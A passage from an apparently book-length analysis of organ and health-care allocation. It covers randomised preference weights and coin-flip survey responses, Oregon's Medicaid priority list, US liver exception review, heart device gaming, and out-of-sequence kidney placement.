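All these corrections still produce a single set of weights, which the software applies every time. If 60% of respondents prefer one kind of patient to another, that kind always gets priority. In Freedman's 2020 follow-up to the Duke study, the other 40% have some influence too.

The method uses the same survey answers, but estimates a range of weights for being young, drinking little and having no history of cancer. The more respondents' answers a set of weights fits, the more common it is in this range. Each time a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set at random and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's kidney. Most draws favour the young light drinker, but occasionally one puts another profile first, as some respondents did. As before, the scores are used only to break ties.

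Freedman looked at where each matched patient's profile stood among the eight in the ranking the software had drawn for that match. With the new method, the average position had a median of 3.24 across the simulations, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 with the single set of survey scores and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. The test somewhat favours the new method, since it uses the same random draws as the matching. Perhaps more telling, the new method still matched popular profiles more often than unpopular ones, but the gap was smaller than with fixed scores.

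Drawing weights at random is fairer to people with minority views and gives patients with unpopular profiles a better chance. But two identical patients could get different results just because the software happened to draw different weights on different days, and a hospital would have to explain that to the one who lost. An exchange that used this method should store every draw so that it can at least reconstruct the decision. Random draws also let prejudiced answers influence some decisions, so the committee must remove any attributes it wants to bar before the drawing starts.

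Some respondents object to the question and would rather not choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups of about 60 people the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also "flip a coin" and did so for 30% of its answers.

The usual assumption is that people who flip a coin see the two patients as equal. If so, it should be safe to ignore the coin flips, or to count each as half a vote for either patient. Neither worked:

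| | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% |
| Group with the coin, ignoring coin flips | 89% |
| Group with the coin, counting each flip as half a vote each way | 77% |

In a larger study with 40 questions per person, McElfresh and colleagues tested several explanations for why people decline to choose. The simplest is that the patients seem too similar. Let d be how much more a person values giving the kidney to the first patient, and λ how readily that person leaves things to chance. Then

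probability of a coin flip = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^(−d))

If λ is 1, a person with a slight preference (d = 0.2) flips the coin 57% of the time, and a person with a strong one (d = 2) flips it 27% of the time. In other versions of the model, people decline to choose when both patients seem very deserving, when neither does, or when each is better in some respect.

No single explanation fitted all 106 people who used the coin at least once. The similarity model fitted 29 of them best, the model in which both patients seem very deserving fitted 22 best, and a neural network, which predicts answers without explaining them, fitted 30 best. These counts are rough because the researchers had only 20 answers per person to fit each model. The counts still suggest that "flip a coin" means different things to different people, and some may not want to be responsible for the choice.

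The option to flip a coin matters most when patients differ only slightly. When one patient had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did so. Software trained on the forced choices would pass over the heavier drinker every time because of one drink a week, which hardly anyone seems to want. A committee that sees many coin flips for such pairs could treat the patients as tied and use waiting time to choose between them. But a coin flip may not mean a tie if people flip because both patients seem very deserving, so the committee would need to ask them why they flipped.

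### Oregon's priority list

The fullest record of a public body correcting survey-based priorities by hand comes from health insurance. In 1989, Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to every legal resident below the federal poverty level. To pay for this, the state planned to rank treatments and cover as many as the budget allowed. A commission of five physicians, four consumers, a nurse and a social worker drew up the list. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) analysed the commission's work for Congress. Terdal's *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (2024) reprints that analysis and the federal government's response to Oregon.

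The commission started with a formula:

cost per healthy year = C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of the treatment, D is how many years the benefit lasts, and NB is the net benefit, the improvement in quality of life on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Panels of clinicians estimated how patients would be doing five years later, with and without treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 residents imagined living permanently with various symptoms and limitations and rated how bad each would be. On average, they took 0.373 off perfect health for needing a walker or a wheelchair they could control themselves, and almost as much, 0.370, for stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea.

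For surgery on chronic ear infections, the clinicians' estimates and the residents' ratings gave an average quality of life of 0.962 with treatment and 0.721 without, a net benefit of 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and the benefit lasted 69 years, so each healthy year gained cost about $90. This precise-looking figure depends on the assumption that 15% of untreated patients would be dead within five years.

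The first ranking, in May 1990, had absurd results that could have led the state to pay for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery. Poor data caused some of these results, but the formula can produce similar ones even with perfect data. A $100 treatment that improves quality of life by 0.1 (where 1 is full health) for ten years costs $100 per healthy year, as does a $4,500 operation that saves a life for 45 years. The formula therefore rates giving 45 people the minor treatment and saving one person's life as equally good uses of $4,500, but most people don't consider them equal.

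### What the commissioners changed by hand

The commission dropped the formula. Its members sorted 709 pairs of illness and treatment into 17 categories, such as maternity care and treatments that prevent death with full recovery, and ranked the categories by discussion and voting. Within each category they ranked treatments by net benefit, ignoring cost. Then they went through the list line by line and moved any pairs that seemed out of place. The legislature funded the first 587 pairs.

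Residents surveyed had taken 0.123 off for having to take prescribed medicine or follow a diet, but the commission also changed this to zero. Its members had a technical reason, because they thought the figure counted the same illness twice. They also made a value judgment, because they didn't consider taking medicine a serious problem.

Many of the moves made sense. Treatment for hepatorenal syndrome, a kind of kidney failure that many clinicians regarded as untreatable, fell from 166th place to 606th. Treatments for Lyme disease, gout and lice rose from below 600th place into the funded part of the list. The categories had misplaced these treatments because a label like "prevents death" gives little information about how well a treatment works or how cheaply it cures someone.

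But the commission changed the list more than its staff realized. They estimated that the line-by-line review had moved about a quarter of the treatments. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the lists before and after, and found that 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% at least 100. Sixty treatments crossed the funding line, 30 in each direction. Cost also became a factor again, and 15 of the 25 treatments that cost $100,000 or more fell at least 100 lines. Nobody could tell from the published list whether a treatment had dropped because of its price, its poor results or the commissioners' view of the patients.

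In their review, the commissioners moved liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis from 263rd to 690th, too low to be covered, while transplants for other cirrhosis stood at 366th. Neuberger and colleagues presented this low rank as the public's own ranking, but residents had never ranked treatments. People at 47 community meetings had said that illnesses related to lifestyle should get low priority, and about two-thirds of them worked in health care.

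A commission that corrects a list by hand could avoid much of this by publishing the old position, the new position and a one-sentence reason for every move. Doing so for a list of 709 lines is tedious, but it is far less work than making the list. The staff would also have seen that they were rewriting most of the list.

### The federal objection

In August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused Oregon the federal waiver it needed to change its Medicaid programme, because its list of treatments rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life was worth less. Under the list's formula, a treatment that saves someone's life and restores perfect health has a net benefit of 1. If the same person survives but needs a wheelchair, the net benefit is 0.627, or 37% less.

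Sullivan's department also argued that people without a disability systematically underestimate the quality of life of those who have it. The commission's report had acknowledged that people who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than did people who had not. This looks like an omission that experts should correct, but using disabled people's ratings would also have had a drawback. If life in a wheelchair is rated nearly as good as any other, saving a wheelchair user's life counts almost as much as saving anyone else's, but a treatment that helps someone walk again counts for very little.

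Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had affected the final list only slightly. The department answered by citing a sensitivity test of the whole list from the state's own analysis. When analysts replaced every survey value with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, more than 50 moved at least 50 places, and one moved 161. The survey still influenced the list even though the commissioners had rearranged so much of it by hand.

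The department also objected to the commissioners' hand corrections, which had moved treatments partly on the basis of "quality of life" and "ability to function". It thought these criteria also favoured people without disabilities. Oregonians had asked for them, though. An organiser of the community meetings told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that people "valued quality of life more than length of life". On liver transplants, the department suggested following Medicare, which covered patients with alcoholic cirrhosis if they had enough social support to help them stop drinking. Oregon would then assess each patient's prospects instead of barring the whole group.

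Some Oregonians suspected that the refusal had more to do with the coming presidential election. Oregon got its waiver on 19 March 1993, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*, and the plan started in February 1994. The agency's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* describes a later method that still ranks categories by public input and the commissioners' judgement. Within each category, it ranks treatments by their effect on health and how well they work, and uses cost only to break ties.

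The legislature decides how much of the list to fund but cannot change its order. John Kitzhaber, in *The Oregon Health Plan*, calls this a firewall between setting priorities, which was meant to be objective, and dividing up money, which is political. It keeps legislators from moving a favoured treatment up the list but doesn't stop the commission from doing so. The argument over quality of life has also continued. In February 2024, Terdal thanked members of a state House committee for backing a bill to ban the use of quality-adjusted life years in the ranking. Quality-adjusted life years are much like the healthy years in the 1990 formula.

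## Granting exceptions to individual patients

Oregon's commissioners moved whole groups of patients up and down a list, but a transplant doctor can ask to move a single patient by requesting an exception. In principle, an exception corrects a patient's score without changing the rule's priorities. The US liver rule is meant to put the patients in most danger first, so a patient in great danger with a low score is ranked too low by that standard. But reviewers also have to decide which dangers count, and some exceptions have served other purposes.

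### What the liver score misses

The MELD score runs from 6 to 40, and higher scores mean a greater risk of dying within 90 days. Dale and colleagues explain that the current version combines the patient's sex with blood tests for bilirubin, creatinine, sodium, albumin and clotting. These tests show how badly the liver and kidneys are failing, but reveal little about a tumour in a liver that otherwise works or an infection that keeps coming back.

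McDermott (2025), in *Updates to National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Guidance & Further Alignment*, describes two routes to a higher score. For nine diagnoses, including the most common liver cancer, the OPTN has written exact criteria, and a patient who meets them gets the exception automatically. All other requests go to the National Liver Review Board. The OPTN publishes guidance for these cases, which is not binding policy. Since 2025 it has recommended a score for many more conditions, usually relative to the median score at which patients near the donor's hospital get a transplant:

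| Condition | What the hospital should show | Recommended score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked liver veins | Treatment has failed, and there is no cancer outside the liver | 3 below the median |
| Fluid around the lungs | At least a litre drained on each of four occasions in four to six weeks | 3 below the median |
| Scarred, narrowed bile ducts | Two hospital stays in a year with a bloodstream infection or severe sepsis | 3 below the median, or the median in severe cases |
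| Abnormal liver blood vessels that strain the heart | Scans of the vessels and evidence of heart failure | 3 below the median, or the median in severe cases |
| A liver full of growing cysts | Medical or surgical treatment has failed | The median |

The guidance recommends no exception for severe itching alone, because there is too little evidence that it makes patients more likely to die while waiting. Such itching affects most patients with some bile duct diseases, ruins their sleep and can lead to skin infections. The recommendation is consistent with a rule about urgency, but leaving quality of life out of the rule was a value judgement. The Oregonians who valued quality of life more than length of life might have decided differently.

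Other exceptions are based on more than urgency. Older guidance gave extra priority to some patients whose first transplanted liver had come from a donor whose heart had stopped. Surgeons are warier of using such livers. The committee supported the priority to encourage the use of these livers, even though the patients did about as well on the waiting list as others who needed a second transplant. Patients who need a liver and an intestine together can ask for 6 points above the median, plus 3 more for every 90 days they wait, partly because few donors suit them.

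### Five reviewers and three appeals

On OPTN's request form, the doctor can ask for the standard score or for a score a chosen number of points above or below the median. Under OPTN's *National Liver Review Board Operational Guidelines* (2020), the system sends the request to five randomly chosen reviewers, who are mostly surgeons and liver specialists appointed by transplant programmes. Separate panels handle cancers, other adult diagnoses and children. Each reviewer has seven days to vote before the case passes to someone else. The request succeeds only if four of the five approve it, and the 2025 version of the guidelines keeps this voting rule.

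This is a demanding threshold. Suppose 60% of all reviewers would approve a certain request. If five of them vote independently, the chance that at least four approve is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.34

With a simple majority, the same request would succeed 68% of the time. If 90% of reviewers would approve it, it would pass 92% of the time under the four-vote rule. Clearly strong cases therefore nearly always succeed, while the outcome for a borderline patient depends heavily on which five reviewers the system happens to pick.

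Only the hospital can appeal, not the patient. The first appeal goes back to the same five reviewers. The hospital can read their comments and respond to the ones who voted no, but a patient who was assigned stricter reviewers by chance is still at a disadvantage unless the response changes someone's mind. The second appeal is a conference call with at least five other board members, where a doctor from the hospital may argue the case. Approval requires a majority plus one, such as four votes out of five or six out of nine. The last appeal goes to the OPTN's liver committee, where a simple majority is enough.

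An exception takes effect automatically if reviewers fail to decide the request within 21 days. It also takes effect if too few members join the conference call twice in a row.

Random assignment prevents a hospital from choosing sympathetic reviewers. The review is confidential, but the guidelines do not require the hospital's name to be hidden from the reviewers. Reviewers might trust a famous programme's account more than a small one's, and removing the name would be an easy way to prevent that.

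### Calculating an exception score

Most liver exceptions give the patient a score 3 points below the median MELD score at transplant. According to OPTN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, analysts calculate this median from a year of transplants at hospitals within 150 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. They exclude transplants from living donors, from donors whose hearts had stopped and from more than 500 miles away, as well as transplants to patients in the two most urgent classes, who rank above everyone with a score. If the circle contains fewer than two active liver programmes or fewer than ten suitable transplants, they widen it in steps of 50 miles.

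The score therefore depends on where the donor is. Suppose a man in Arizona has liver cancer, a calculated MELD score of 12 and an exception worth 3 below the median. A woman on the same list has no exception and a calculated score of 25. The medians come from OPTN's *Median MELD at Transplant by Donor Hospital* (2026), which took effect in March 2026:

| Donor's hospital | Median | His score | Her score | Who ranks higher |
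|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, Arizona | 31 | 28 | 25 | He does |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 29 | 26 | 25 | He does |
| Page, Arizona | 27 | 24 | 25 | She does |

The example assumes the two patients are equal on distance and blood type, which also affect the ranking. If her score were 26, she would go first for a liver from Phoenix too, because the rule breaks ties between adults in favour of calculated scores. Neither patient's doctor can know the man's score in advance, because the computer works it out only when a donor appears.

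Until June 2022, the OPTN calculated the median around the patient's hospital. Two neighbouring hospitals could have medians of 29 and 30, so equally sick patients competed for the same liver with different scores. The OPTN now calculates the median around the donor's hospital, so it is the same for everyone on a match run.

An exception score also cannot fall below 15, because the rule offers a liver to patients nationwide who score above 15 before offering it to most of those who score below. Patients with liver cancer must wait six months before their exception counts, and until then they are listed under their calculated score.

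### How many requests succeed

Exceptions became far more common in the years before national review. In 2004, 445 patients on the liver list (2.9%) had one. By 2014, 2,318 patients (15.9%) did.

Eleven regional boards decided the requests in those years. In *United Network for Organ Sharing regional variations in appeal denial rates*, Gish, Wong and colleagues found that some boards refused far more appeals than others, and argued for a single national board. OPTN (2017) proposed common guidance and new voting procedures to reduce regional differences. A national board replaced the regional ones on 14 May 2019.

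The most detailed recent figures are for liver cancer. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) covers 4,179 first requests that did not qualify for automatic approval, submitted for 3,124 patients between July 2022 and July 2024. Reviewers approved 84% and refused 15%, and hospitals withdrew the remaining 1% after approval. The overall success rate must be higher, since the study left out automatic approvals and requests that succeeded because reviewers missed the deadline.

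UNOS, the contractor that has long run the OPTN's computer system, reported in *Two-year monitoring report summarizes National Liver Review Board activity* that the approval rate for first requests fell under the national board, while the software approved a larger share of requests without review.

Exception patients also lost some of their advantage on the waiting list. Foutz, Noreen and colleagues (2022), in *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board*, found that exception patients received a smaller share of liver transplants than before, among both adults and children. Patients ranked on their calculated scores got transplants at a higher rate. The two groups' rates of dying or becoming too sick for surgery also moved closer together, which suggests that the new exception scores better matched patients' real risk.

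It is unclear how much of this the board itself achieved, because other changes could also have affected who got a liver. As OPTN (2022) notes, exception scores stopped rising automatically on the day the board started work. The OPTN also changed the areas over which hospitals share livers in early 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted transplants.

The 2022 switch to the donor's hospital had less effect on deaths. *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report* (Schumacher, 2025) compared the two years before the switch with the two years after. Transplant rates rose for patients with and without exceptions. Deaths and removals for being too sick fell slightly in every group, but the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance.

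### What an exception costs other patients

Granting one patient an exception can make others wait longer, because it does not increase the supply of livers. Suppose four patients have scores of 30, 27, 25 and 22, and a fifth has liver cancer and a score of 12. An exception raises the fifth patient's score to 26. The patients with scores of 25 and 22 each drop one place, although their health has not changed. If three livers arrive that month, the third goes to the patient with cancer instead of the patient with a score of 25.

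That may be the right result if the cancer is the greater danger. But points help one patient only because others don't have them. If reviewers gave all five patients 14 extra points, the order would not change. A doctor who requests points is doing what the patient would want, and usually doesn't know who will drop a place as a result. Only the reviewers have the job of considering that other patient.

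Before 2019, a patient with liver cancer waited six months and then received an exception score of 28, which the OPTN equated with a 35% risk of dying within three months. The score rose every three months until it reached 34, whether or not the cancer had grown. Other patients had to be sicker to compete, and many doctors believed that exceptions were driving up the score everyone needed for a transplant.

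Tying exceptions to the median tends to limit the damage. The calculation includes transplants for patients with exceptions, so if many of them get livers at 3 points below the median, the next median falls and so do their scores. For example, suppose eleven patients near a donor's hospital had these scores at transplant:

20, 22, 26, 26, 26, **29**, 31, 33, 35, 37, 40

The median is 29, so an exception gives a score of 26. If two more patients with exceptions had received the livers that went to the patients with scores of 31 and 33, the median would be 26 and a new exception would give a score of 23. Early results fit this pattern. *An Early Look at the National Liver Review Board* (Noreen, Hirose and colleagues, 2020) found that the median score of exception patients at transplant fell from 29 to 28, while it stayed at 29 for everyone else.

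Some exceptions may still be too generous. Dale and colleagues cite a finding that patients with exceptions for liver cancer survived longer after their transplants than patients without exceptions, and see a risk of over-correction. This is fairly weak evidence, because the liver rule ranks patients by their danger before a transplant, and a patient with cancer and a working liver might be in great danger then and still recover well. A better test is whether exception patients die or drop off the list less often than others with similar scores.

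Dale and colleagues also object that exceptions undermine a score meant to be objective. But using only blood tests does not make a formula fair to patients whose risk it consistently underestimates. Instead of granting exceptions, a committee can sometimes correct the formula. The current version of MELD gives women 1.33 extra points because older versions underestimated their risk. These points are added automatically, so women do not need a persistent doctor to request them.

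### Balloon pumps and heart priority

A doctor can also raise a patient's priority by choosing a different treatment. The 2018 heart rule sorts adults into six tiers of urgency, partly by the device that keeps them alive. A balloon pump, which inflates inside the main artery to help the heart, puts a patient in the second tier. A durable pump implanted in the chest usually puts a patient in the fourth, a lower priority than under the old rule. Balloon pump use before transplant then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%.

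Anagnostides and colleagues call this manipulation, in which doctors choose a device by its tier, "the device game" and consider it rampant. More than three times as many patients were getting the pump that earned the higher tier. This pump can reduce blood supply to the abdominal organs, and longer use is associated with more bleeding. Doctors have since moved towards a more advanced temporary pump, but the incentive to choose a device by its tier remains.

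A more charitable reading is that doctors were correcting a crude rule. Each tier groups together very different patients. Among patients in the top tier who died waiting, a quarter died within 13 days of joining the list and another quarter survived for more than 118 days. A doctor whose patient is deteriorating fast may see a balloon pump as the only way to get the patient a rank that reflects the danger. The rule could also have made the pump a better treatment, because a temporary device makes little sense for a patient who will wait a year but may be the best choice for one who can expect a heart within weeks.

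The rule very likely contributed to the jump, since patients' hearts did not change that much when it took effect. But the size of the jump does not show how many of the extra pumps were unjustified. Patients' blood pressure and heart output just before they got the pump would be better evidence. If patients who got pumps after 2018 were clearly healthier than those who got them before, gaming would be the likelier explanation. If they were just as sick, doctors had probably started using the pump on patients who would previously have received something else.

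Both explanations can be true, even of the same doctor. A doctor who sincerely believes a patient needs a heart urgently has a strong reason, when the medical question is close, to choose the device that brings one sooner. A rule with fewer sharp boundaries, such as a composite score, would reduce the temptation, because a small change in treatment would raise the patient's priority only slightly instead of by two whole tiers. Anagnostides and colleagues warn, however, that doctors could still influence the facts that go into the score.

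Heart programmes can also request an exception openly. OPTN's *Review boards* shows that doctors in another region decide each adult request. From October 2025 to September 2026, for instance, Region 6 reviewed requests from Region 1. Reviewers from another region are less likely to have patients of their own competing for the same heart.

### Lung exceptions and British liver appeals

A separate national board reviews lung exceptions. It also handles a route that the OPTN opened for young children in 2013, after a court case over one child's place on the list. The composite score limits the effect of an exception based on urgency. If the board accepts that a patient is likely to live three months without a transplant instead of the predicted six, the patient gains about 6 points, which a long distance from the donor can easily outweigh.

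In Britain, liver appeals instead decide whether a patient may join the list at all. In its selection policy, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) expects all centres to use the same criteria. Since 2011, a national panel has considered patients who do not meet them. Each of the seven liver centres has one vote, but the centre that submits the appeal cannot vote, so approval requires four of the remaining six votes. Except in the most urgent cases, approved patients get no extra priority and are ranked by the UK liver score like everyone else.

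The British panel will generally consider patients with a better than even chance of living five years after a transplant. It can take poor quality of life into account if treatment has failed and a transplant is expected to help, so severe itching might count in Britain, though it would not in the US.

Appeals are rare. The panel received 149 between 2011 and 2020. It approved 128 and refused 19, and centres withdrew the other two. It approved 93% of super-urgent appeals for adults and 80% of the rest. Most refusals involved cancer. Of the 118 adults whose appeals it approved, 95 received a liver, and 90% of those were alive five years later. Five-year survival after standard, non-urgent first transplants is about 83%, but the patients who won appeals had a median age of only 39, so they might have been expected to live longer anyway.

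### Keeping exceptions honest

Written criteria are the simplest safeguard. With them, every hospital knows what to submit, and software can approve routine cases. For example, hospitals used to have to send cases to the review board when doctors had diagnosed liver cancer with a newer kind of ultrasound, because the criteria listed only other scans. The OPTN's 2025 revision added the ultrasound, so these patients can now qualify automatically. The revision also removed a rule that tumours of one type must fill no more than half the liver, because members thought nobody could measure this reliably.

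OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Subcommittee* (2025) reports that the subcommittee's chair asked whether software could approve requests for other diagnoses that reviewers nearly always accept. That would save time, but a high approval rate may partly reflect hospitals holding back weak cases they expect reviewers to refuse. Hospitals could submit more of those cases if approval were automatic. The liver committee had a similar worry about a rare benign tumour with about 40 diagnoses a year, and added a minimum number of tumours to one of its new criteria.

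Criteria and review boards still rely on what the hospital reports. Programmes already have to submit measurements to support their choice of device, but Anagnostides and colleagues think this leaves too much room for gaming. They propose random audits of device use, with a penalty if a board finds that a doctor cannot justify the device.

Audits can work even if inspectors check few cases. Let g be what a programme gains from an unjustified pump, q the chance of an audit and f the penalty. If an audit always detects the problem, gaming stops paying when

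q × f > g

If auditors check one case in 20, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain, g. But auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly condemn one justified pump in ten, a penalty of 20g means an honest programme would face an average penalty of 0.05 × 0.1 × 20g = 0.1g for every patient it treats properly. Some doctors might then avoid pumps for patients who need them. The case for audits comes from economic theory rather than a trial in transplantation, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a badly designed audit could backfire. A programme could start with audits that carry no penalty, which would at least show how often doctors and auditors disagree.

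Comparing granted with refused requests can show whether reviewers make sensible distinctions. In the study that UPMC describes, refused patients had more aggressive liver cancer. They averaged 44.9 nanograms per millilitre of a protein that signals such tumours, compared with 15.5 for approved patients, and their tumours were slightly larger and more numerous. Scott Biggins, a co-author of the study and chair of the OPTN's liver committee, takes this as evidence that automation has not gone too far and that reviewers still use sound judgement.

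The comparison shows that reviewers were not voting at random. But aggressive cancer also makes waiting more dangerous, so it is a reason to refuse a liver only if the transplant is likely to fail. To find out whether the refusals were right, researchers would need to follow both groups and count how many patients died, dropped off the list or did well after a transplant from a living donor.

Even then, the refused patients would be sicker to begin with. Researchers could avoid this problem because reviewers are assigned at random and some are presumably stricter than others. They could compare patients whose first five reviewers were strict with patients whose first five were lenient, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. If the patients with lenient reviewers got more transplants but were no more likely to be alive a few years later, the board could probably refuse more requests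 safely. If many more of them survived, the board would have to weigh that against the harm to the patients they had overtaken.

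## Bypassing the ranked list to place an organ

Staff at an organ procurement organisation can set aside the whole ranking in a single night without asking any reviewer, whereas a doctor who wants an exception for a liver patient has to persuade four of five reviewers. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that staff skipped patients for nearly 20% of US transplants from deceased donors in 2024. In one case, a kidney went to a man 3,557 places below a patient staff had skipped. Most research on the practice concerns kidneys, but staff also bypass the lung list, overriding weights that came partly from patients and the public.

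### Why staff leave the match run

The usual reason for bypassing the list is that refusals are using up the time a kidney can spend on ice. In March 2021, the OPTN began sharing kidneys across circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* describes more offers and longer searches for some kidneys since then, and Cron (2023) found that organisations had to offer a kidney to significantly more centres before one accepted it.

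Some of the delay arises because the software ranks patients before the first offer, but doctors may get biopsy results only after they have removed the kidney. Bioethics Today's *Out of Sequence Offers* explains that the match run still puts young patients first when a young donor's kidney has a poor biopsy. Their surgeons may prefer to wait for a better kidney. A 65-year-old further down the list might do well with this one, but staff can't offer it to that patient until the surgeons for the younger patients have refused it.

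The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which certifies procurement organisations, has added to the pressure by holding them accountable for how many of their organs reach a patient. Some commenters objected that organisations can run out of time to place an organ. According to a plan the OPTN wrote for HRSA in March 2025, CMS replied that the constraints of the allocation system did not justify failing to place a transplantable organ. CMS cited the clause that lets a transplant programme use an organ for any suitable patient if the organ would otherwise be wasted.

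Anagnostides and colleagues also suspect less urgent motives. Calling one willing hospital takes much less work than making a long series of offers, and an organisation may favour hospitals it has good relations with.

### Open offers

Staff who leave the match run usually make an "open offer". They contact a transplant centre that they expect to accept the kidney, and the centre chooses which of its patients gets it (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026). The ranking therefore determines neither the centre nor the patient. Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, found that nearly all out-of-sequence kidney offers in 2022 and 2023 were open offers.

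Staff enter a bypass code on the match run for each patient they skip. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026), an interview with two researchers, reports that the skipped patient's hospital may not know a kidney was available. So its doctors have no chance to say they would have taken it.

### How much the practice grew

Counts of kidneys placed by bypassing the list differ because researchers define them differently. A 2025 study of recipients' socioeconomic status in JAMA Internal Medicine counted 342 such transplants in 2020 (2%) and 2,927 in 2023 (16%), according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). Anagnostides and colleagues give 18% for 2023.

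A coding problem probably explains most of that gap. Codes 861 to 863 show explicitly that staff left the match run, but staff can also choose "other" and type a reason. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* searched the typed reasons and found 430 more bypassed kidneys in 2023, up from 122 in 2021. Adding the 430 to 2,927 gives 3,357, about 18% of 2023 transplants.

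Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, also searched the typed reasons, for terms such as "expedited" and "open offer". They counted a kidney as out of sequence if a bypass code appeared above the patient who accepted it. For example, if a donor's two kidneys went to patients 30 and 150 and the first bypass code was at position 100, only the second kidney counted. Their yearly figures add up as follows:

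| Year | Kidneys placed out of sequence | Median list position at the switch* | Median number of centres with an offer before the switch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 10 |

*For donors whose other kidney went to a patient in sequence.

The 2024 total was 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors. By then all 56 procurement organisations had bypassed the list for a donor's second kidney, compared with 15 in 2020.

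Staff give up on the list earlier than they used to, but the fall from position 393 to 28 makes the change look larger than it is. Measured in centres, the fall is from 14 to 10. The 2021 rule brought more hospitals into the upper part of each list, so 28 places now cover nearly as many centres as 393 once did.

Other studies report different shares. Liyanage and colleagues report nearly 20% for 2022 and 2023 together. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, found 11.8% for the same two years, after excluding donors with missing data or non-standard allocation and counting only the three explicit codes. Comparing an earlier figure from one study with a later figure from another could therefore show a false rise or fall.

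Even the wider counts may be too low, because in some open offers centres enter refusals for all the patients ranked above the one they choose. Yu and colleagues note that researchers cannot distinguish these placements in the records from ones that followed the list.

### Who receives the kidneys

In the 2025 socioeconomic study, patients who received bypassed kidneys were more likely than others to be older and privately insured, and less likely to have been on dialysis. Jesse Schold told CU Anschutz that there might be underlying reasons those patients got those organs, but that the field had to recognise a potential problem.

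Yu and colleagues compared the recipients of two kidneys from the same donor, one placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among patients who had been on dialysis, recipients of in-sequence kidneys had spent a median of 4.7 years on it, compared with 2.7 years for recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys. Black patients received 40.3% of the in-sequence kidneys and 32.4% of the out-of-sequence kidneys. Private insurance paid for 23.0% of the in-sequence transplants and 29.1% of the out-of-sequence transplants.

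The ranking accounts for some of this, because a patient several hundred places down the kidney list will usually have waited less. Insurance earns no points, but the insurance gap may also partly reflect waiting time, because most Americans who stay on dialysis become eligible for Medicare. The difference in education is harder to explain this way. Of the patients who got bypassed kidneys, 29.9% had a college degree, compared with 25.5% of those who got in-sequence kidneys.

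Liyanage and colleagues found that recipients were more likely to be female than the patients whom staff had skipped, while Yu and colleagues found that they were more likely to be male than the recipients of the donor's other kidney. Both findings can be right because the studies used different comparison groups.

Much of the inequality may begin with the choice of hospital. Liyanage and colleagues found that kidneys placed by bypassing the ranked list went disproportionately to large centres and to centres with more White and more educated patients on their waiting lists. A procurement coordinator could produce this pattern without knowing anything about the patients, by calling the hospital most likely to accept the kidney.

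### Whether bypassing saves kidneys

*Good news for the weekend?*, by aritang, quotes a later Times report that procurement organisations had told the newspaper they skipped patients only to place organs at risk of going unused. The Times found that they often did it to save time and money and to steer organs to favoured hospitals. The same organisation can skip patients for different reasons on different occasions, so any defence of the practice has to rest on how many kidneys it places that would otherwise go unused.

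National trends do not suggest that bypassing the list gets more kidneys used. In the socioeconomic study, the proportion of kidneys that went unused rose by 6.8% between 2020 and 2023, while bypassing rose almost ninefold. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that bypassing had no appreciable effect on kidney use over the same years. It also found that 41% of bypassed kidneys had a KDPI below 50%, which puts them in the better half of donor kidneys.

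The OPTN makes a similar argument in a notice to its members, which The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reprints. It adds that the organisations that bypass the list most also tend to have the most unused organs.

But hard-to-place kidneys could lead to both more open offers and more unused kidneys. Suppose an organisation recovers 100 kidneys one year and 20 go unused. The next year it accepts older and sicker donors, recovers 130 kidneys, starts making open offers, and 35 go unused. The unused share has risen from 20% to 27%, but if 42 would have gone unused without the open offers, the offers saved seven kidneys. The OPTN's plan mentions research in which organisations that bypassed the list more often also had lower-quality kidneys and did more biopsies.

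A better test would compare the two kidneys of one donor, which are about as similar as any two kidneys can be. They share the donor's age, medical history and KDPI, as well as whatever the KDPI misses about the donor, such as an infection that worries surgeons. If a hospital accepts one of them through the ranked list, poor donor quality is a weak excuse for bypassing the list with the other.

Yu and colleagues used this design. Their study covers 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors, all of whom had at least one kidney placed out of sequence. For 4,313 of these donors, about half, staff placed one kidney in sequence and bypassed the list for the other. The recipients' median position on the list was 9 for the kidneys placed in sequence and 462 for the others.

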